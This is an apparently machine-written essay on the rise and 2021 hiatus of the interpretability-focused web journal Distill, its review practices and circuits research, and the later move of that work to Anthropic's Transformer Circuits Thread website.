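# The closing of the journal Distill in 2021 and the move of interpretability publishing to AI company websites

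## What Distill was and how it worked

Distill was a peer-reviewed web journal of machine learning that ran from 2016 to 2021. Its articles were web pages, often with interactive diagrams, and it became best known for essays on what happens inside neural networks. Chris Olah and Shan Carter, then both at Google, founded it, and a small group of volunteers edited it on top of their research jobs. The editors stopped taking submissions in July 2021. By December, several of the journal's central authors had moved to the AI company Anthropic and begun publishing on their own website.

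A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights automatically until the outputs are good, so a network can work well while its makers have little idea how. Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained network computes and why it produces its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to reverse engineer a network's internal parts into steps a person can follow. A circuit is a group of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as a few units that respond to wheels and windows and feed another unit that responds to cars.

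Machine learning researchers mostly publish at conferences after peer review, in which a committee or editor asks outside experts to assess a work before accepting it. Many also post preprints, which are papers put online before or without peer review, usually on the server arXiv. Both routes normally produce a PDF, the format Distill's founders wanted to get away from.

### From a blog to a journal

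Distill ran informally for several months before its founders called it a journal. Its list of articles ends with four pieces from 2016: an overview of attention in neural networks, a guide to t-SNE (a method for drawing high-dimensional data as a flat map), an account of the checkerboard patterns that spoil some generated images, and a set of visualisations of a network that produces handwriting. These pieces already had the features the journal later advertised. On Distill's overview page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, the editors highlighted the t-SNE playground and the handwriting model, which let readers enter examples and watch the network's internal activity change.

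Distill formally launched on 20 March 2017. In a post on Google's research blog that day, Carter and Olah (2017) described the journal as an independent organisation and named OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research (the research arm of the start-up investor Y Combinator) as collaborators. For OpenAI, Brockman and Karpathy (2017) announced that Andrej Karpathy would join the steering committee and that Greg Brockman was helping to fund a prize for clear explanation. Mohamed and King (2017) announced that DeepMind was sponsoring the prize and that Shakir Mohamed had a seat on the committee. Nielsen (2017) wrote as a committee member from YC Research. Company researchers therefore edited and advised the journal from its first day, so its claim to independence was based on the venue and had little to do with where they worked.

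Carter and Olah wanted a new venue so that researchers could get credit for explanatory work. They argued that of the many existing conferences and journals, none was devoted to explanation, and the older ones could not publish interactive diagrams. A researcher who spent months on an interactive diagram had nothing to list as a publication. The usual workaround was to wrap the real contribution in a conventional paper, which doubled the effort. A journal with Google Scholar entries, a serial number for libraries, and standard citations would remove the problem. In their closing notice (Distill, 2021), the editors called the journal an "adapter" between traditional and online publishing.

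Olah also had personal reasons. He had a popular blog of deep learning explanations, and in its farewell post Olah (2017) admitted to worrying that explaining other people's discoveries was second-rate work. He put $25,000 of his own money into setting up the prize. He also objected to publishing joint research on blogs. He wrote that a personal blog gives most of the credit to its owner, and that an organisation's blog shuts out collaborators from elsewhere and often plays down the individuals who did the work. Distill would list authors and affiliations at the top, as any paper does, and otherwise stay in the background. Much interpretability research later appeared on AI companies' own websites, which are close to the organisational blogs he had criticised.

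The prize went badly at first. It drew 59 submissions, including lecture series that ran for many hours, which the editors had no process for judging. By August 2018, they had still not awarded the prize.

### Research debt

Two days after the launch, the founders published *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017), an essay that set out the theory behind the project. They borrowed the idea of technical debt from programming, where a team that takes shortcuts to write software quickly has to fix them later. They argued that researchers do something similar when they rush out results without explaining them, because everyone who comes afterwards has to work out the explanation again.

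They use the term "interpretive labour" for the effort of getting an idea from one person to another. An author can put in more of it so that readers need less, or the reverse. In a group of N researchers who all want to follow one another's work, each person writes one explanation, which takes effort a, and has to understand everybody else's, which takes effort b apiece. Each person's total effort is therefore roughly a + bN. Only the reading part grows with the field, so they argue that poor explanation does more harm in a large field. Past a certain size, people give up on following everyone's work and specialise, and the field fragments. Olah's own blog illustrated the benefit of clearer writing. An average post had 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second would save more than a day of human time.

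Olah and Carter used "distillation" to mean improving ideas as well as the prose that explains them. They thought a good explanation often changes the idea, through better notation or a better picture, and that finding one can take as much understanding as the original discovery. In their experience, plenty of people wanted to do this work, but few did because they lacked a career path, places to learn and examples to follow. They thought the underlying problem was that colleagues did not count explanation as a research contribution. They also considered bad incentives, such as wanting one's work to look difficult, but thought these were not the main factor.

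The essay does not measure research debt, and it bases its diagnosis on what the two founders had seen around them. Its arithmetic is sound enough as far as it goes, but the founders were betting that a journal would give explainers the recognition the essay said they lacked. By 2021 the editors no longer believed it would. The idea of research debt has lasted better than the remedy. Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) still uses it as a starting point for new tools, though it gives the wrong launch year for the journal.

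### The path of a submission

Distill's submission guide lists four kinds of work that the journal accepted: new research, exposition such as reviews and tutorials, non-technical commentary, and "resources and artifacts" such as datasets or tools. None had a word limit. The editors warned that an article that met their standard often took more than 100 hours to write and illustrate.

An author first built the article as a web page with Distill's free template and stored it in a repository on GitHub, a site where programmers keep code and a record of every change to it. The repository could stay private as long as the journal's reviewers had access. The author then emailed the editors, who under the policy of August 2018 considered only complete articles and judged them as they stood. Before that, the editors had coached authors through drafts and found the work exhausting.

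An editor first assessed whether the piece looked like a fit, which took about one to four weeks. If it did, the editor recruited outside reviewers with the relevant expertise, and the review ran for roughly one to three months. Reviewers and authors conducted it in GitHub's issue tracker, which programmers use to report and discuss bugs. These were loose estimates, and the editors cautioned that much depended on how quickly authors responded. Greydanus (2020), in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, advised future authors to expect both the writing and the review to take about twice as long as for a conference paper, but he still recommended the experience. He was not a neutral source, since he had written his article with Olah and later helped draft the closing notice. He said the editors had taught him to write for a smart undergraduate instead of for one of his professors.

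Distill required an article to advance the research community's dialogue, communicate outstandingly well, and show scientific integrity. Its public reviewer worksheet divided these criteria into eleven questions, each scored from 1 to 5. Only one was about the significance of the contribution. Five were about communication: structure, writing, diagram style, diagram impact, and readability given the difficulty of the topic. The other five covered whether the evidence supported the claims, whether the authors examined their own limitations, how easily others could replicate or falsify the results, whether the authors cited relevant work, and how honest the article was overall. A new state-of-the-art benchmark result would have added very little to an article's score. Conjecture was welcome if the author labelled it as such.

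When the editors accepted an article, they made its repository public and moved it to the journal's GitHub account. Anyone could then read the reviews, the authors' replies and earlier drafts. If an article was rejected, the author decided whether to share the reviews. Every article had a DOI, the permanent identifier that libraries and citation databases use, and a Creative Commons Attribution licence, which lets others copy and adapt the text and diagrams if they give credit. The archive remained available after the journal closed, and a June 2024 copy of Distill's GitHub listing shows 55 public repositories, including an example article for authors to clone.

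Review was supposed to continue after publication. Readers could open issues on GitHub, moderators would sort them, and if an author ignored a serious objection, the editors might print it in the margin of the article. In an editorial update, Distill (2018) reported that readers were sending corrections, editing articles more thoroughly and starting discussions with authors. The 2024 listing shows around twenty unresolved issues each on an introduction to graph neural networks and an article on Gaussian processes. Some of those may be trivial, but a system like this needs someone to keep responding to issues.

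Editors could not handle articles they had written or could not judge objectively. In such cases, an acting editor from the research community who was independent of the authors took over. Critics complained about these cases, which were common because few people could write for Distill and the editors were among them.

The other rule was against dual submission. Distill's editors would not take an article substantially similar to one formally published elsewhere, and were wary of anything already published informally. They wanted people to treat Distill as a primary publication and feared it would become a place for the "accompanying blog post" to an arXiv paper. Under this rule, authors could not simply turn a finished conference paper into a Distill article and get credit for both.

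### A map the reader can explore

Much of Distill covered subjects other than interpretability, such as optimisation, speech recognition and the need for social scientists in AI safety. The interpretability essays gained most from the format because their evidence was mostly pictures, far too many to fit in a paper.

The basic technique was feature visualization, which Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) used in *Feature Visualization* to study what makes a given neuron in an image-recognition network fire. They started with an image of random noise, calculated how changing each pixel would change the neuron's activity, altered the image slightly in the direction that raised it, and repeated this for 2,560 steps. On its own, this procedure produces a kind of optical illusion, full of fine patterns that excite the neuron but mean nothing to a person. To suppress patterns that only work at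 one exact position, they shifted, rotated and rescaled the image slightly at each step. They also changed the image's mathematical representation to damp the fine noise. The resulting pictures suggest what a neuron responds to, such as fur or balls. One neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars. An online appendix showed the result for every channel of the network (a channel is one detector applied across all positions in the image), and the three researchers also released their code.

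A picture of each neuron gives no overview, and neurons rarely act alone. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) mapped a whole layer. They fed a million photographs into InceptionV1, a well-known image classifier from 2014, and for each photograph recorded the activity of all the neurons in the layer at one random position. A standard algorithm then laid out the million resulting lists of numbers on a plane so that similar ones sat close together. They drew a grid over the plane, averaged the activity within each cell, and used feature visualization to turn each average into a small image. They labelled each cell with the category it most supported. On the finished map, animal heads shade into fur and then into legs, and the ground under the legs gives way to beaches and open water.

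On paper, the atlas would be a large and rather confusing poster. On the web page, readers could open it full-screen, move between layers to watch vague patches sharpen into distinct objects, and choose a category to see which regions counted towards it. They could also check the paper's examples. Carter and colleagues admitted that they had cherry-picked the regions in one comparison, between fireboats and streetcars, to keep the text short. The other regions were a little further down the page, so readers didn't have to take the selection on trust as they would have in a PDF.

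The authors also used the map to predict how an image could be altered to fool the network. Comparing the regions for "grey whale" and "great white shark", they noticed a detector that seemed to respond both to a shark's teeth and pink mouth and to the red stitching on a baseball. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's classification changed to great white shark. To test such changes more widely, they tried ten pasted objects on 1,000 images each. About two in five images flipped to the intended category, rising to about one in two when they could choose the best corner and size for the object. They compared each object with a patch of random noise to rule out that covering part of the picture was enough to change the result.

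People found the weaknesses by looking at the map, which is decent though modest evidence that it reveals something real about the network. The authors tested one model, pointed out that automated attacks work far more reliably, and warned that the layout depends on the settings of the algorithm that draws it. A smooth path across the map, from one fruit to many, may not correspond to anything smooth inside the network. The authors also supplied notebooks, which are documents of working code that run in the browser, so that readers could look for patches of their own. The editors called this "active reproducibility" because it makes a result convenient to rerun, whereas an ordinary code release only makes rerunning it possible.

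Carter and Olah were both authors, so under the conflict rule Phillip Isola, a computer vision researcher, served as acting editor. The article links to three reviews, two anonymous and one signed by David Bau, another researcher in the field.

### The Circuits thread

The atlas showed which features a layer contained but not how the network built them. The Circuits thread, which ran from March 2020 to April 2021, explored that process and what people could learn by studying a single network, again InceptionV1, neuron by neuron and connection by connection.

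*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) opened Distill's Circuits thread on 10 March 2020 with three claims labelled speculative: networks consist of features that people can understand, weights connect these features into circuits that people can also understand, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. The paper defined a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activity, often just one neuron, and a circuit as a set of features with the weighted connections between them.

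Their leading example was the curve detector, a neuron that responds to a curved edge at a particular angle. They gave seven arguments that such neurons detect curves. For instance, images optimised to excite them contain curves, and as a curve rotates, one neuron stops firing and the neuron for the next angle starts. The circuit arguments relied on the network's weights. The connections from an earlier, cruder curve detector form a five-by-five grid of weights, and the positive ones lie along a curve. In another circuit, the network processes left-facing and right-facing dog heads along separate pathways that inhibit each other, then merges them. A third circuit was less encouraging, because the network forms a clean car detector out of wheels and windows, then in the next layer spreads it over neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues named this "superposition" and acknowledged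 that neurons with several unrelated meanings were a major obstacle. They called their evidence that circuits recur across networks anecdotal.

*Curve Circuits*, a later instalment published in January 2021, directly tested the explanation of how curve detectors work. The researchers set the weights of an artificial network by hand, following their understanding of the algorithm, and compared its curve detectors with those learned in training. The two sets responded similarly across a range of curve sizes and angles.

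A study of one family of neurons was a small and odd topic for a full paper, and suited neither a conference nor Distill's standard article. The editors had also worried in 2018 that their high standards were discouraging people from sharing early results. To address both problems, they experimented with the thread, a series of short articles on one research programme that grew under one heading over time, with critical comments by experts from neighbouring fields and an open channel on the chat service Slack. Each instalment had its own DOI, formed by adding a suffix to the thread's, so that others could cite it separately. The editors planned to try two threads and then reconsider. The second was about self-organising systems, such as simulated cells that grow into a pattern.

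The thread's invitation to readers was more unusual than its diagrams. Anyone who disagreed with an article or wanted to study an unexamined neuron could join the channel, talk to the authors and propose the next instalment. Existing contributors decided what went in, and an uninvolved editor stepped in only if they disagreed. The stated procedure did not mention outside reviewers. On paper, the thread was closer to a research group running its own series than to the journal's normal review. That group was largely corporate, and *Zoom In* lists OpenAI as the affiliation for all six of its authors. Some of the thread's authors later set up their own site at Anthropic, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, keeping the format and most of the name. Its home page lists the Distill series as the original.

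## Why the editors stopped and argued for self-publication

The last article in the Circuits thread came out in April 2021. On 2 July the editors announced that Distill was going on hiatus, in an essay that Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata, Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam drafted for the editorial team. The editors said they were burnt out. They had also changed their minds about what a journal could do for this kind of work, and they used much of the essay to argue that researchers should publish most papers themselves.

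### Warning signs in 2018

The editors had described many of the same problems in August 2018, seventeen months after the launch. The journal looked successful from the outside. By the editors' count, it had more than a million readers and an average of 23 citations per paper. That average would have put it in the top 2% of journals in a standard index, although they admitted that the comparison favored a journal with only 12 papers. They worried about having published so few and wondered whether to change their standards, but decided that a small, "bespoke" journal was fine as long as the articles were outstanding.

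The workload was harder to dismiss. The editors knew from the start that most researchers lacked the design skills a Distill article needed, so they had offered to help with the design themselves. Coaching an author could take 20 to 80 hours per article. The editors were proud of some of the resulting articles, but they had taken on far more work than they could handle, and some authors got slow, indecisive reviews.

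The prize for clear explanation had stalled too. Olah, Greg Brockman, Google's Jeff Dean, DeepMind and the Open Philanthropy Project (a grant-making foundation) had endowed it with $125,000, enough for twelve awards of $10,000. The judges aimed to decide by the end of each February. The editors partly blamed their own perfectionism for missing that date and set a new target of Thanksgiving 2018. Distill's page about the prize still describes the awards as annual and lists no winners.

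The editors responded with the rules of August 2018, which ended the coaching and set out how to appoint acting editors. Conflicts of interest came up often in such a small community, and until then the editors had asked the steering committee for someone independent each time. They recruited Arvind Satyanarayan, a specialist in data visualisation, as an editor, and said they might slowly expand into other sciences if they found the right people.

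At first this seemed to work. ML Anthology's *Distill 2019* lists eight papers for the following year, only two with Olah as an author. ML Anthology's *Distill 2021* lists ten, but five were instalments of the Circuits thread and two belonged to the thread on self-organising systems. Olah co-wrote six of the ten. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the journal stopped taking submissions halfway through that year, but by then Distill rarely published researchers with no connection to the editors or the threads.

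The editors did not fully stop coaching authors. In 2021 they wrote that they had reduced it over time but that each article still needed significant work from them. The 2018 rules changed the editors' obligations to authors but not the standard for articles, which very few people could meet. When a promising article arrived with poor diagrams, an editor could reject it or spend some weekends helping to improve it. Greydanus still received a lot of coaching on an article published in 2019, although the old rules may have applied to it, since the new ones exempted articles already submitted.

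### Whether a journal gives explainers credit

In 2018 Distill's editors still held the founders' theory that a journal could win academic credit for explanatory work, but by 2021 they had dropped it. They now thought the venue made little difference to most institutions, because the more liberal ones would take a good article seriously wherever it appeared and the more conservative ones wouldn't, even if it had passed peer review. If so, a journal can help only at undecided institutions, and the editors evidently didn't think there were many.

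The editors gave no evidence for this beyond their own impression. They didn't survey their authors or describe anyone whose Distill article had counted for nothing in a job application. They were also badly placed to find out, because many of the journal's most frequent authors worked at Google or OpenAI, where managers already valued such articles. The theory was really about university researchers whose careers depend on a publication list, and Distill published too few of them to provide much of a test.

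Olah's own life is a small counterexample. In *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, an 80,000 Hours interview from August 2021, he talked about winning a Thiel Fellowship, which gave him $100,000 to work on his own projects instead of going back to university. He thought the endorsement had mattered more than the money. Unsupportive adults became supportive once an outside body had backed him, and he concluded that unusual things are much easier to do with a third party's validation. Distill had relied on the same mechanism, which its editors had given up on a month before the interview. The two cases differ, since the adults in a teenager's life are presumably easier to persuade than a tenure committee, and a $100,000 fellowship is a stronger endorsement than acceptance by a young journal.

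The editors' other reason for dropping the theory is better supported. They argued that even with full credit, few people would produce Distill-style articles, because the work takes so much effort and an unusual combination of scientific and design skill. Olah's old blog posts support this. Most took him 50 to 200 hours each with no journal involved, so the effort comes from the form itself. In the interview he attributed his early success to a similar combination of skills, saying that he was not exceptionally good at machine learning or at drawing, but for a while may have been the best person in the world at the two together. Hamidah Oderinwale, who reviewed the journal's history for the Topos Institute in 2025, also found that each piece needed a visualisation expert, a web developer and a subject specialist, and that the team never made its methods easy enough for others to copy.

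However, the time researchers will spend on a diagram depends on the credit they get for it. If universities counted one interactive article as three conference papers, more people would learn to make diagrams. For this reason, Oderinwale includes recognition in her explanation. Academics are often too busy for work that doesn't advance their careers, so until universities change what they reward, a journal like Distill will mostly attract people from outside academia. She and the editors agree that the journal failed to change conservative institutions. The editors concluded that a journal was the wrong tool, while she concluded that it needed help from elsewhere, such as grants for explanatory work and citation measures that compare similar kinds of work.

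The rule against dual submission made authors choose between Distill and a conference for the same material. If the editors were right in 2021 that conservative institutions ignored Distill papers, authors who chose the journal had given up a publication that those institutions would have recognised.

The Distill team named four ways the journal had been valuable: coaching authors, providing a free article template, publishing excellent articles by its own members, and giving others encouragement and community. None of these strictly requires anyone to accept or reject papers. The template clearly doesn't, since many people used it without any involvement with the journal. The case is less clear for coaching, because authors put up with harsh criticism of their diagrams at least partly in the hope of being published, and an editor with no journal to run would have had less reason to spend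 a week helping a stranger.

### Coaching authors and judging them

The editors wrote that feedback and mentorship were the largest part of Distill's work behind the scenes. For some early articles they had spent more than 50 hours helping with diagrams, prose and the overall approach. They came to think that a journal is a poor way to provide this help. A good mentor takes on a few people with similar interests and starts when their project does, whereas an editor gets whoever submits, often when the article's basic approach is already settled and the most useful advice would be to start again. Many authors also didn't realize how much work remained.

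The editor who had worked on an article also had to decide whether to publish it. Distill's editors found this hard for both editor and author, because someone who had championed an article for weeks might then have to reject it. In 2018 they had already called the double role paralysing. Sometimes an editor contributed so much that the authors offered co-authorship. Accepting would have been a fair reward for tens of hours of work, but an author can't judge their own article independently. A colleague could make the decision instead, but publishing the article would still add to the editor-written articles that critics disliked.

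This is the most convincing part of the essay. The conflict follows from the two roles themselves, and the editors had reported it in 2018, when they weren't yet justifying a decision to close the journal. But it is an argument against giving both roles to one person, and the editors had in principle already fixed that by withdrawing the coaching. By their own account, review had become much slower and more like review at a typical journal, and they were no longer sure it was worth the authors' time. Coaching had worn the editors out, but they couldn't see much reason for Distill to exist without it.

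The editors attributed their burnout to conflicting goals and a standard they couldn't keep up. They wanted to mentor people but also had to reject them, and they wanted to write beautiful articles while running an independent venue. They constantly felt they were falling short, both of that standard and of what they owed to anyone who submitted, which had no clear limit. Spending fifty hours on someone else's article was comparable to writing a short one of their own, but nobody saw that work.

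Several volunteers had burned out, which the editors took as a sign that the journal's structure was partly responsible. They may well be right, but people doing a demanding second job for free would probably burn out under any structure.

### The argument for self-publication

The essay's broader argument depends much less on Distill's troubles. Posting papers on arXiv has become the main way of publishing in many areas of physics, and much machine learning research appears there too. The editors expected a large share of publishing to move to self-publication, possibly with new kinds of review that no publisher controls. Authors who publish their own work can release it as soon as it is ready, in whatever format suits the material, without having to fit the scope of an existing journal.

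The editors also argued that incentives favour informal review. In formal review, the authors have the most at stake but almost no control. The editor and reviewers lose nothing if the process takes another month, and the reviewers usually have too many papers to read already. Many authors also send drafts to colleagues before submitting. The authors, who are in the greatest hurry, organise this informal review themselves. Their colleagues are trying to help someone they know and don't have to decide whether to accept the paper. The editors said this feedback is often faster, more constructive and more relevant than a journal's.

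This is a believable description of how papers get better, and most researchers would probably recognise it. But informal review is a weak check for the same reasons that it is pleasant. The author chooses who reads the draft and can ignore what they say. A colleague doing a favour is more likely to point out a confusing figure than to tell a friend that the main result is wrong. Someone who finds the paper online usually can't tell how carefully anyone checked it.

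Informal review also depends on whom an author knows. Olah could ask some of the best researchers in the field for comments, while a doctoral student in a department where nobody works on neural networks has far fewer people to ask. A version of this objection appears in *An Alignment Journal*, by the founders of a planned journal for research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. They describe feedback on informally published safety research as extremely uneven, with deep expert review often missing for all but the most popular work. Experts generally get no reward for such reviewing because universities regard it as informal. The founders have a journal to promote, but nothing in the Distill essay contradicts them, and its account of informal review assumes an author who has colleagues to ask.

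The benefit of speed is easier to confirm. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes young safety researchers who publish their own work in step with the latest model releases. A review of one to three months, Distill's own estimate, would make that pace difficult. But the article also warns that these researchers may be solving academia's problems by creating new ones, in a community that trains, funds and publishes its own members, who never have to leave what the article calls its ideological island.

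The editors imagined articles on one-off sites that belonged to no particular author or institution, which David Ha and his collaborators had already shown was possible, or on a hypothetical "Distill Arxiv" for web pages. They did not argue for company websites, and they still shared Olah's old objection to organisational blogs. They considered arXiv neutral enough, but it accepted only PDFs. By 2025, Oderinwale noted, arXiv had begun to offer papers as web pages too, although its submission requirements still made interactive ones difficult to publish.

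### What the editors conceded to journals

The editors granted that journal review has real benefits. It can catch misinformation and irreproducible results, and it spares readers some papers that aren't worth their time. Junior researchers may get feedback they couldn't get elsewhere. Groups at different institutions have to deal with one another's criticism. Double-blind review, which hides the names of authors and reviewers from each other, may also make the outcome fairer. But the editors doubted that journals were the most effective way to get these benefits, or that the benefits justified the enormous burden on everyone involved.

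The editors discussed errors at the greatest length. They reckoned that for every paper where the public has a strong interest in avoiding misinformation, such as one about COVID, there are thousands read only by a handful of specialists, the same people a journal would ask to review them. They were also unsure how many errors peer review catches. They would have preferred to concentrate reviewing on important and controversial papers, an approach they had tried in Distill's discussion articles. In this format, from 2019, invited researchers published tests and criticisms of one paper, and its authors replied. The editors found that reviewers would put in orders of magnitude more energy when the paper mattered to the community and their reviews would count as scientific contributions.

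The point about small audiences doesn't fit Distill's papers well, though it may be true of most papers. The journal told prospective authors that tens of thousands of people read its articles, and it aimed them at non-specialists, most of whom couldn't check the research themselves. An article that makes a difficult result feel obvious to thousands of such readers seems like a good candidate for an outside check before it appears.

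The discussion article is also weak evidence for self-publication. Somebody at Distill had to organise the six comments and the original authors' responses that it published, and nobody has that job when everyone publishes on their own site. The editors' lessons from the experiment better support a different sort of journal, one that reviews a few papers very thoroughly and gives the reviewers credit.

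The editors said only that they suspected journals weren't very effective at giving junior researchers feedback or promoting fairness, and that they would like to free up energy for better approaches, which they didn't name. They didn't directly address filtering or how to get rival groups to engage with one another. The second omission is more serious, because an author's friends are the people least likely to provide a rival's criticism.

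The editors allowed exceptions, writing that centralised bodies resembling journals probably have an important and lasting role in a few cases. They didn't say which cases, but their examples suggest papers whose errors could hurt the public and papers that a research community considers important but disagrees about. The second group could be quite large in a young field.

### Problems particular to Distill

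Some of these complaints apply to any journal. Reviewers have too much to read, authors wait a long time for responses, and work that falls between two subjects is hard to publish. These complaints are the essay's support for a general move to self-publication, and the editors drew least on Distill's own record when making them.

Most of what exhausted the editors was peculiar to Distill. Editors at an ordinary journal find reviewers, read the reports and make a decision. They don't redesign authors' diagrams, and they rarely do enough work on a paper to deserve co-authorship. Distill also drew its editors and many of its authors from the same small group of people, a problem that larger fields mostly avoid. Its closure therefore shows that a few volunteers could not keep Distill going, but it doesn't show that independent journals fail in general.

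The editors stressed in the essay that they were unpaid but, oddly, didn't discuss whether paying someone would have helped. The prize was legally separate from the journal, so they couldn't simply have spent its $125,000 on salaries, but donors had been willing to fund something very close to the journal. Paying for the coaching may also have been affordable. At 20 to 80 hours each, the eight articles of 2019 would have taken 160 to 640 hours, or four to sixteen weeks of full-time work. Reviewing and work on rejected submissions would have added to that, perhaps by a lot. Even so, the total looks like roughly one person's job, which the editors had divided among several people who already had jobs.

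Two commenters disagreed about this in an online forum discussion, *How to get more academics enthusiastic about doing AI safety*. The first thought money could fix the problem entirely, because senior editors were spending 50 hours on a draft and the journal could have hired less senior machine learning practitioners, designers and web engineers to do much of that work. The second thought Distill needed at least two full-time editors who shared its vision. This commenter argued that training junior staff who lacked the editors' taste would be more work, for the first six months or so, than doing everything oneself, and that the few people able to run such a journal would mostly rather do research.

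Both were judging from the outside, and they disagree less than they seem to. Each assumed that the journal needed paid staff, and the second would still have been excited to see someone try again with proper funding. The main question was whether suitable people could be found, since the editors themselves had identified a shortage of skill. Salaries would have removed the strain of a second job, but editors would still have found it hard to reject an author after weeks of coaching, and conservative departments would still have been reluctant to count interactive articles.

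*An Alignment Journal*, written by the founders of a planned alignment journal, says that philanthropists will fund the journal and acknowledges that they will naturally influence how it develops. Distill's unpaid editors did not have to worry about funders' influence, although most of them worked for companies with an interest in the field.

### The pause and what followed

The editors announced a one-year break starting on 2 July 2021 and said they might extend it indefinitely. They would continue with papers already under review. Existing threads could keep adding articles, and the journal might publish commentary in limited cases. Everyone else was welcome to self-publish with the Distill template or submit to VISxAI, a workshop for visual explanations of AI.

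The editors preferred stopping to carrying on half-heartedly, partly because they worried that Distill's existence might discourage someone who could do the job better from starting. People discussing the future of publishing also kept citing the journal as a model to follow, when its own editors had stopped believing in the model and knew that the effort behind it was unsustainable. They considered handing it over to new editors but decided against it because they felt that much of Distill's value lay in its "weird and idiosyncratic vision", which they wanted to preserve.

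Leaving open a return fits awkwardly with the editors' worry about standing in someone's way. Anyone thinking of founding a similar journal in the summer of 2021 had to consider that Distill might be back within a year, and the editors were keeping the name. They did help by leaving the template free for anyone to use. Still, stepping aside seems to have made little difference, since Topos Institute still found no successor nearly four years later. If Distill had been holding back many would-be founders, at least one should have started a journal by then. The lack of a successor better fits the editors' other explanation, that very few people have both the skills and the time.

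Two more articles appeared after the announcement, both on 2 September 2021 and both about graph neural networks, which work on data such as molecules and social networks, where the connections matter as much as the items. *A Gentle Introduction to Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Reif and colleagues, 2021) explained the components and the reasons behind the design choices. *Understanding Convolutions on Graphs* (Daigavane, Ravindran and Aggarwal, 2021) covered the mathematics, with a panel where readers can change the coefficients of a filter and see the effect on a grid of pixels. The two articles link to each other as companions. Both are good examples of the patient explanations of other people's discoveries that the founders had wanted from the start. Neither was written by Olah or anyone else who drafted the essay.

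Distill seems to have published nothing after the two articles on graphs, which are still at the top of its front page. The list of issues in its *Information for Archivists & Librarians* ends with volume 6, issue 9, from September 2021. Neither thread gained another instalment, and the editors apparently never used the option of publishing commentary. The year-long hiatus was due to end in July 2022, but the journal did not reopen, and its front page carries no later announcement. The submission page now describes the hiatus as indefinite, and the overview page describes Distill as a journal that "operated 2016-2021".

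## How company websites took over the role

Early in 2021, before the hiatus began, Olah and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. That December, Anthropic's interpretability researchers opened the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for their attempts to reverse engineer transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models.

The continuity between the two threads owed a lot to Olah, because few of the old Circuits group went with him to Anthropic at first. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) appeared on the new site in its first few months, and Olah was the only one of the paper's 26 authors who had also worked on *Zoom In*. Shan Carter, who had founded Distill with Olah, had joined Anthropic by January 2024, when both signed a note on the team's priorities in its *Circuits Updates*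 (2024). Nick Cammarata, who had helped draft the hiatus essay, was still at OpenAI in 2023.

### David Ha's model

The researchers explained on the home page of their site, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, why they had built it. They wrote that interpretability research benefits a lot from interactive articles and that "previously we would have submitted to Distill". With the journal on hiatus, they were copying David Ha, a machine learning researcher who simply made websites for his research projects. They cited *World Models*, his interactive article about an agent that can practise a game inside a simulation it has learned. The passage is still in a June 2025 copy of the home page, but it probably dates from the site's opening, because it mentions "our paper" in the singular.

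Distill's editors had recommended self-publishing in July 2021. Ha and his collaborators built their articles with the journal's free template and hosted them on GitHub Pages, a service for simple websites. The editors liked this approach because an article on its own site isn't on anyone's "home turf".

The Thread follows Ha's model only in part. Its address doesn't contain Anthropic's name and has the same unusual ending as Distill's, .pub, which looks like a nod to the journal. But each of Ha's sites held one project, while the Thread collects years of work by one company's team and links to Anthropic at the top of the page. The original text raised the possibility of "collaborations with other institutions". By February 2026, the home page was headed "Anthropic's Interpretability Research", and its introduction described the aims of the company's team. This makes the Thread quite close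 to the organisational blog that Olah had criticised in 2017, though individual researchers fare better on it than he had feared.

### What the researchers kept and what they dropped

A paper on the Thread looks much like a Distill article. Olsson and colleagues listed their names, affiliation and publication date at the top, with symbols marking the core contributors, and ended with a statement of who did what. Olah had complained that company blogs play down the people who did the work, and these statements largely address that complaint. The statement in the Thread's first paper names the person who discovered a particular mechanism, the person who drafted the text and the people who ran the computing cluster.

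The researchers also kept the format of a journal reference. Their suggested citation for the first paper puts "Transformer Circuits Thread" in the field for the journal's name, though it gives a web address and no DOI. Other researchers now cite the Thread the same way. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, which the interpretability company Goodfire published on its own website, lists the Thread as the place of publication for a 2025 Anthropic paper. A reader unfamiliar with the field could easily mistake the Thread for a journal.

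The interactive diagrams have survived too, and recent work on language models needs them at least as much as the vision research did. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which the team published in July 2026, introduced the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates how a small change in the model's internal activity at one layer would affect the chance of each word in its vocabulary appearing, now or later in the text. The researchers averaged this effect over a thousand prompts to separate what the activity generally makes the model likely to say from how it is used in any one prompt. For a new prompt, the lens produces a ranked list of words at every layer and every position in the text.

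Even a short prompt produces hundreds of these lists. When the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the words "halfway" and "done" rose in the lists, although neither was in the prompt or the answer. In the web version, readers can move the pointer over a grid of these lists, pin a word and follow its rank through the layers. A PDF could show the two words the researchers picked out, but readers couldn't see what else was in the lists.

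No one outside Anthropic has the power to reject a paper on the Thread. Distill had acting editors for papers by its own staff, and it published the reviews of accepted articles. On the Thread, colleagues sometimes do the editing. The notes in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) have credits such as "edited by Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson", who are both on the team. Some papers also include comments from outside researchers whom the authors invite.

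The change was smaller than it sounds for contributors to the original Circuits thread, who had already mostly decided among themselves what went in. However, Distill still owned the site, and it had no jobs to fill or products to sell. By contrast, the April 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* opens with the company's job openings in mechanistic interpretability.

### From finished papers to lab-meeting notes

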